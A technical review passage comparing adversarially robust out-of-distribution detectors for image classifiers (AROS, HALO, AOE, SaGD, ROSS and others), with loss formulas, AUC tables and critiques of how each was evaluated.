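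None of the eight test sets contained CIFAR images, and some, such as handwritten digits, are very easy to distinguish from CIFAR-10. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) retested ATD on individual datasets. With the outliers attacked at 8/255, its AUC was 99.4% on handwritten digits but only 60.5% on CIFAR-100 images. The feature extractor in this retest was trained without the additional images used in the original, and restoring such images raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 68.1%. ATD's high average therefore still depends considerably on far outliers.

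RODEO, a method from 2024, also supplements its real outliers, using a pretrained model that links images and text. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, attacked RODEO and several other detectors at 8/255, altering both the familiar images and the outliers. One of RODEO's developers led this comparison, so it is not fully independent. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, RODEO's outliers helped with the scene photographs of LSUN, where its AUC under attack was 85.1% and ATD's was 68.1%. They hardly helped with the nearer outliers of CIFAR-100, where the scores were 37.8% and 37.1%.

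### AROS: outliers in feature space and a stability loss

Mirzaei and Mathis proposed a method of their own, AROS, that needs no outlier images. It makes outliers in feature space and then tries to cancel the effect of an attack inside the network. Training has three stages:

1. Adversarially train a large classifier on the familiar images and remove its last layer, so that it outputs features $r$.
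2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. Draw fake outliers from it, keeping only points where the density is below 0.001.
3. Train a small additional network to separate the real features from the fake ones. The probability it gives to the fake class is the detection score.

The small network contains a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer in which the features start at $z(0) = r$ and follow $dz/dt = h(z)$ for a fixed time, where $h$ is a trained function. A point where $h(z) = 0$ is an equilibrium, because features placed there do not move. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if features that start near it converge to it.

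For example, if $dz/dt = -(z - z^*)$, a displacement of 1 from $z^*$ shrinks to $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$ after the five time units that AROS uses. AROS is designed to place familiar images and outliers at different stable equilibria, so that a small displacement caused by an attacker decays before the final decision.

With many features, stability depends on the matrix $A$ of derivatives of $h$ at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part. A simple way to ensure this is to make each diagonal entry negative and larger in size than all other entries in its row combined. The training loss encourages this:

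$$\text{cross-entropy} + \|h(r)\|_2 + 0.05 \exp\Big(\sum_i A_{ii}\Big) + 0.05 \exp\Big(\sum_i \Big[\sum_{j \ne i} |A_{ij}| - |A_{ii}|\Big]\Big).$$

The second term puts the features near an equilibrium and the last two make it stable. (The paper prints the third term with a minus sign in the exponent, which would reward positive diagonal entries, the opposite of what the theory requires.) The last two terms act on sums over all rows, so they do not enforce the stability condition in each row. The theory also sets no limit on how far an attack can move the features before they enter this layer, so AROS has no certificate.

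The evaluation attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, using 1,000 PGD steps from ten random starting points to target the detection score. The table gives the AUC in percent for CIFAR-10 detectors before and after the attack.

| Test outliers | ALOE | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8 / 16.1 | 82.0 / 37.1 | 75.6 / 37.8 | 88.2 / 80.1 |
| House numbers | 83.5 / 26.6 | 87.9 / 39.0 | 83.0 / 38.2 | 93.0 / 86.4 |
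| Places | 85.1 / 21.9 | 92.5 / 59.8 | 96.2 / 70.2 | 90.8 / 83.5 |
| LSUN | 98.7 / 50.7 | 96.0 / 68.1 | 99.0 / 85.1 | 90.6 / 82.4 |

On CIFAR-100 images, AROS more than doubled the previous best score under attack. AutoAttack and an adaptive version of it lowered the AUC only slightly further, to 78.9% and 76.4%. A CIFAR-100 detector tested on CIFAR-10 images had an AUC of 74.3% without an attack and 67.0% under PGD. An ImageNet detector kept AUCs between 68.1% and 75.3% at an attack radius of 4/255.

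These would be by far the best results for near outliers, but an ablation gives reason to doubt them. Without adversarial training of the feature extractor, AROS still had an AUC of 56.7% on attacked CIFAR-100 images. A radius of 8/255 normally gives an attacker almost complete control over a plainly trained network. The stability layer receives only the features, so it cannot distinguish an attacked outlier from a familiar image if their features match. By comparison, ATD had an average AUC of 2.9% with both sides attacked when it used a plainly trained extractor.

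Gradient masking is a likely explanation. A layer that shrinks a displacement by a factor of 150 shrinks the attacker's gradient by the same factor, and most of the attacks depended on that gradient. Replacing the stability loss with ordinary cross-entropy cut the AUC under attack from 80.1% to 17.6%, but the stability loss could have produced the higher figure either by making the model more robust or by making the attack fail. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search, so its result is some evidence of real robustness. A more direct test would push an outlier's features toward those of an in-distribution image before they reach the stability layer.

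The location of the fake outliers mattered less. Drawing them from random noise unrelated to the familiar features lowered the AUC under attack on CIFAR-100 images only to 76.5%. One reason may be that the density threshold does not reliably select unusual points. For a standard normal distribution in eight or more dimensions, the density is below 0.001 even at the centre, so the threshold would exclude nothing. In practice, the points it selects depend on the scale of the features.

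### HALO: separate terms for the target and for robustness

HALO (Helper-based AdversariaL OOD detection) is much closer to RATIO. It keeps the real outliers, the uniform target and the search around both familiar images and outliers, but splits each loss into two parts. One part uses the unaltered image, and the other penalises the largest change in the prediction within the ball. Lyons Keenan and colleagues took this split from TRADES, which applies it only to familiar images.

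For a familiar image $x$ of class $y$ and an outlier $z$, the losses are

$$\ell_{\text{in}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{u \in B_\infty(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(u)\big) - \gamma \log p_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{x}),$$

$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z) \,\|\, U\big) + \beta \max_{u \in B_\infty(z,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z) \,\|\, p(u)\big).$$

Training minimises the average of $\ell_{\text{in}}$ plus $\eta$ times the average of $\ell_{\text{out}}$, with $\beta = 3$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 2$ by default. The last part of $\ell_{\text{in}}$, the "helper", doubles the perturbation found by PGD to get $\tilde{x}$. Its label $\tilde{y}$ is the prediction of a network with standard training at the original perturbation. This discourages the network from keeping its prediction constant much farther from the input than necessary, which would reduce accuracy.

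Once the network gives a uniform prediction on an unaltered outlier, the second part of $\ell_{\text{out}}$ becomes $\mathrm{KL}(U \| p(u))$, which is RATIO's outlier penalty up to a constant. The two methods therefore agree when training has succeeded, but they differ before then. If a network is equally overconfident throughout the ball, HALO's robustness penalty is zero, and only the first part of $\ell_{\text{out}}$ lowers the network's confidence.

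That first part also reverses the order of the distributions in the earlier penalty. As written, it equals $\log K - H(p(z))$, where $H$ is the entropy. It has the same minimum, but its gradient is weak at high confidence. With ten logits of $(10, 0, \dots, 0)$, the gradient on the top logit is 0.004, compared with 0.90 for the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method below. The training outliers were images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, in classes that did not appear in the tests. The attack took 40 PGD steps at 8/255. The first three AUC columns average the published results for six sets of outliers.

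| Method | No attack | Outliers attacked | Both attacked | CIFAR-100 images, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 96.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 64.6 | 0.5 | 49.8 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 58.6 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 59.0 | 35.9 | 53.7 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 72.3 | 48.9 | 60.5 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 79.6 | 61.8 | 67.5 |

TRADES never trains on outliers, yet it does slightly better under attack than ALOE, RATIO's $\ell_\infty$ counterpart. Adding attacked outliers therefore does not guarantee more robust detection than good adversarial training on familiar images. HALO's much higher scores suggest that the form of the loss matters as well as the outliers, although its helper term may explain part of the gain.

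In a two-dimensional toy problem, a detector trained against attacks on only the familiar data or only the outliers remained vulnerable to attacks on the other. Training against both kinds of attack protected it against both. In the image experiments, changing the relative weight of the two robustness terms moved the average results by less than one percentage point, as long as neither weight was extreme.

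Part of HALO's lead over ATD depends on the amount of data. When both methods had additional training images, HALO's average AUC with the outliers attacked was 80.1% and ATD's was 79.8%. ATD was far ahead on handwritten digits, and HALO was far ahead on textures and house numbers. They were within two points of each other on the other three sets.

The attack on HALO passed several checks for gradient masking. Raising the number of steps from 40 to 120 lowered the average AUC on attacked outliers by only 0.03 points. A gradient-free search and images crafted against ATD both did less damage than PGD. However, PGD minimized the entropy of the prediction, as in ALOE's evaluation, so it can stall at the uniform predictions that HALO trains for on outliers. An attack that maximized log-confidence might find more failures.

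HALO does not solve the problem of many classes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, no method in the comparison had an AUC above 50% when both the familiar and the out-of-distribution inputs were attacked.

### Energy compared with the uniform target

Other methods change the quantity that the attacker raises or lowers during training. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp f_k(x).$$

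Large logits give a low energy. One can read $\exp(-E(x))$ as an unnormalised density, under which inputs with higher energy are rarer. An energy-based detector therefore rejects inputs whose energy is too high.

Confidence depends only on the differences between the logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10. The table shows this for ten classes.

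| Logits | Confidence | Cross-entropy to uniform | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten zeros | 10% | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| Ten tens | 10% | 2.3 | −12.3 |
| One ten, nine zeros | 99.96% | 9.0 | −10.0 |

The prediction in the second row is uniform, so a confidence-based detector would reject the input. An energy-based one would consider it more familiar than the confidently classified input in the third row. The definitions give simple links between the three quantities:

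$$\log \mathrm{Conf}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) + E(x), \qquad L_{\text{uni}}(x) = -E(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k(x).$$

Neither ACET's penalty nor RATIO's can set the energy of an outlier, because adding the same constant to every logit changes $E$ without changing either penalty. Energy does have one advantage for an attacker, because its derivatives with respect to the logits never all vanish, even at a uniform prediction. The derivative with respect to logit $k$ is $-p_k$, and these derivatives always add up to −1.

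### Adversarial Outlier Exposure

In 2025, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, used energy to perturb training outliers. Their method, AOE, moves each outlier $z$ by a single step that lowers its energy:

$$\hat{z} = z - \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z E(z)\big).$$

The network then trains on unaltered familiar images and on $\hat{z}$, using the usual cross-entropy to the uniform distribution for $\hat{z}$. The paper prints this cross-entropy with the opposite sign. The training outliers are about 10,000 images from BigGAN, an image generator trained only on the familiar data.

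AOE thus resembles ACET with one step instead of 40, but ACET searches for the point where the loss is highest, while AOE's step is based on the energy. These goals differ because a step that raises all logits equally lowers the energy without changing the loss.

Botschen and colleagues fine-tuned plain networks for ten epochs with $\epsilon = 0.5$. They tested each network twice, using confidence as the score and then energy. The figures are AUCs in percent on unaltered outliers, averaged over eight sets.

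| Training | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, confidence | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.4 | 86.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| Outlier Exposure with random noise | 94.7 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
| AOE | 95.1 | 96.8 | 86.1 | 93.7 |

AOE improves ordinary detection over Outlier Exposure, which ACET and RATIO generally did not. Accuracy hardly changed, at 94.4% on CIFAR-10 compared with 94.6% for plain training. But adding random noise alone to the outliers gave most of AOE's improvement over Outlier Exposure with the energy score, 2.8 of the 3.0 points for CIFAR-10 and 6.7 of the 9.3 for CIFAR-100. The test sets also leave out the hardest near outliers, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

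The evidence for robustness is much weaker. Botschen and colleagues attacked the outliers with a single gradient step that raised the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the uniform distribution. This attack targeted the training loss rather than the detector's energy score. AOE's AUC stayed well above 50% even at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with that radius could replace an outlier with a real CIFAR photograph and bring the AUC far below 50%, so the result mainly shows that the attack was weak.

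In the paper's experiments, training with PGD instead of the single step consistently gave worse results. With a single step, AOE needs little compute to train, but it is unclear whether the method protects against an attacker who takes more than one step.

### Sharpness-aware training without outliers

Li, Chang and Chen (2025) introduced SaGD in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. It trains a network to group the familiar classes tightly in feature space, without using outliers or a uniform target. A new input counts as an outlier if its features are too far from those of its $k$-th nearest training image.

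SaGD perturbs the familiar images during training with Jitter, an attack that rescales the logits and adds noise to the attack's objective. It combines this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which applies a worst-case search to the network's weights instead of its input:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} L(\theta + v).$$

In each training step, the method first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then updates the original weights with the gradient computed at that point. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Li and colleagues use a version adapted to curved spaces, because they place the features on a sphere and in a hyperbolic space.

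They report an average AUC of 94.8% for CIFAR-10 over unaltered images and five kinds of attack at 8/255, compared with 87.4% for ATD. For CIFAR-100, the averages were 87.6% and 77.4%. Most of the gain came from the adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 average fell to 80.4% without the Jitter training, but only to 94.5% without the sharpness-aware step.

These figures do not show how SaGD would perform against an attacker who targets its detector. The attacks came from a standard software package for fooling classifiers, and the paper describes none that targets the distance score. Under PGD, SaGD's AUC for CIFAR-100 was 88.1%, slightly higher than the 87.3% without an attack, so PGD was clearly not aimed at the detector.

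Azizmalayeri and colleagues had found that the detector OSAD kept an AUC of 81.3% when they altered familiar images to change their predicted labels, but its AUC fell to 54.4% when they attacked its detection score directly. Li and colleagues also report 93.0% for SaGD under AutoAttack, but standard AutoAttack tries to change predicted labels too.

### ROSS: smoothing at test time

The last method leaves the trained network as it is. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, evaluate an existing detection score on 25 copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Their method, ROSS, computes the median $m$ of the 25 scores and their median absolute deviation $s$, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. High scores mean familiar. The final score is

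$$S = \min(\tau, m) + \max(0, m - \tau)\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the value that the medians of 95% of familiar images exceed, and $\lambda = 0.05$. Suppose $\tau = 0.7$. An input with median 0.9 gets a score of 1.4 if the spread is 0.02 but only 1.0 if it is 0.1. An input with median 0.6 keeps the score 0.6 however stable it is. ROSS thus rewards stability only in inputs that already look familiar.

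The stability bonus is based on the idea that noise changes the scores of outliers more than those of familiar images. This held on CIFAR-10, where the spread of the scores alone separated the two with an average AUC of 70.5%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the scores of familiar images changed more, and the AUCs were 34.4% and 38.4%. With the score GEN, a generalised form of entropy, ROSS did no better on unaltered CIFAR-100 data than the median alone (69.8% against 69.9%). With more classes, smoothing therefore seems to matter more than the stability bonus.

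The table gives the AUC in percent for CIFAR-10 when PGD raises the scores of the outliers. The fDBD score estimates how far an input's features are from the class boundaries.

| Score | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Confidence with ROSS | 77.7 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| fDBD | 69.5 | 43.5 | 17.9 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 81.0 | 74.6 | 58.8 |

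With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, ROSS raised the AUC at 8/255 from 5.7% to 37.5% for confidence and from 11.0% to 44.7% for fDBD. These gains are large for networks with no adversarial training, but both results remain below the 50% expected from guessing. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, HALO averaged 79.6% on the same six outlier sets, at the same radius and with the same architecture. Stoica and colleagues describe ROSS as a first line of defence and accept that stronger attacks may still require adversarial training.

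The protection depends on the amount of noise. With GEN as the score and a standard deviation of 0.025, the AUC was 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% with the outliers attacked at 8/255. At 0.1, the figures were 84.7% and 54.3%, and at 0.25 they were 58.8% and 50.5%. The time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds, because a graphics processor can handle the 25 copies together.

The attacks in the table used the gradient of the original score, without the smoothing. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that targets ROSS itself by averaging gradients over random noise. At a radius of 4/255, with five noisy copies, it left the AUC about three points higher than the ordinary attack did. They argue that the original score gives a more precise gradient at this noise level. But an attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that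 does worse has probably not found the weakest points.

Smoothing can in principle give a certified upper bound on the score under attack, but not a useful one at these radii. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, an $\ell_2$ change of size $r$ cannot raise the median score above the $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantile of the unchanged image's noisy scores. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255 on a CIFAR image allows an $\ell_2$ change of up to 0.43. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is therefore above the 99.999th percentile of the noisy scores. 25 noisy copies are too few to estimate this bound, which may be close to the highest possible score.
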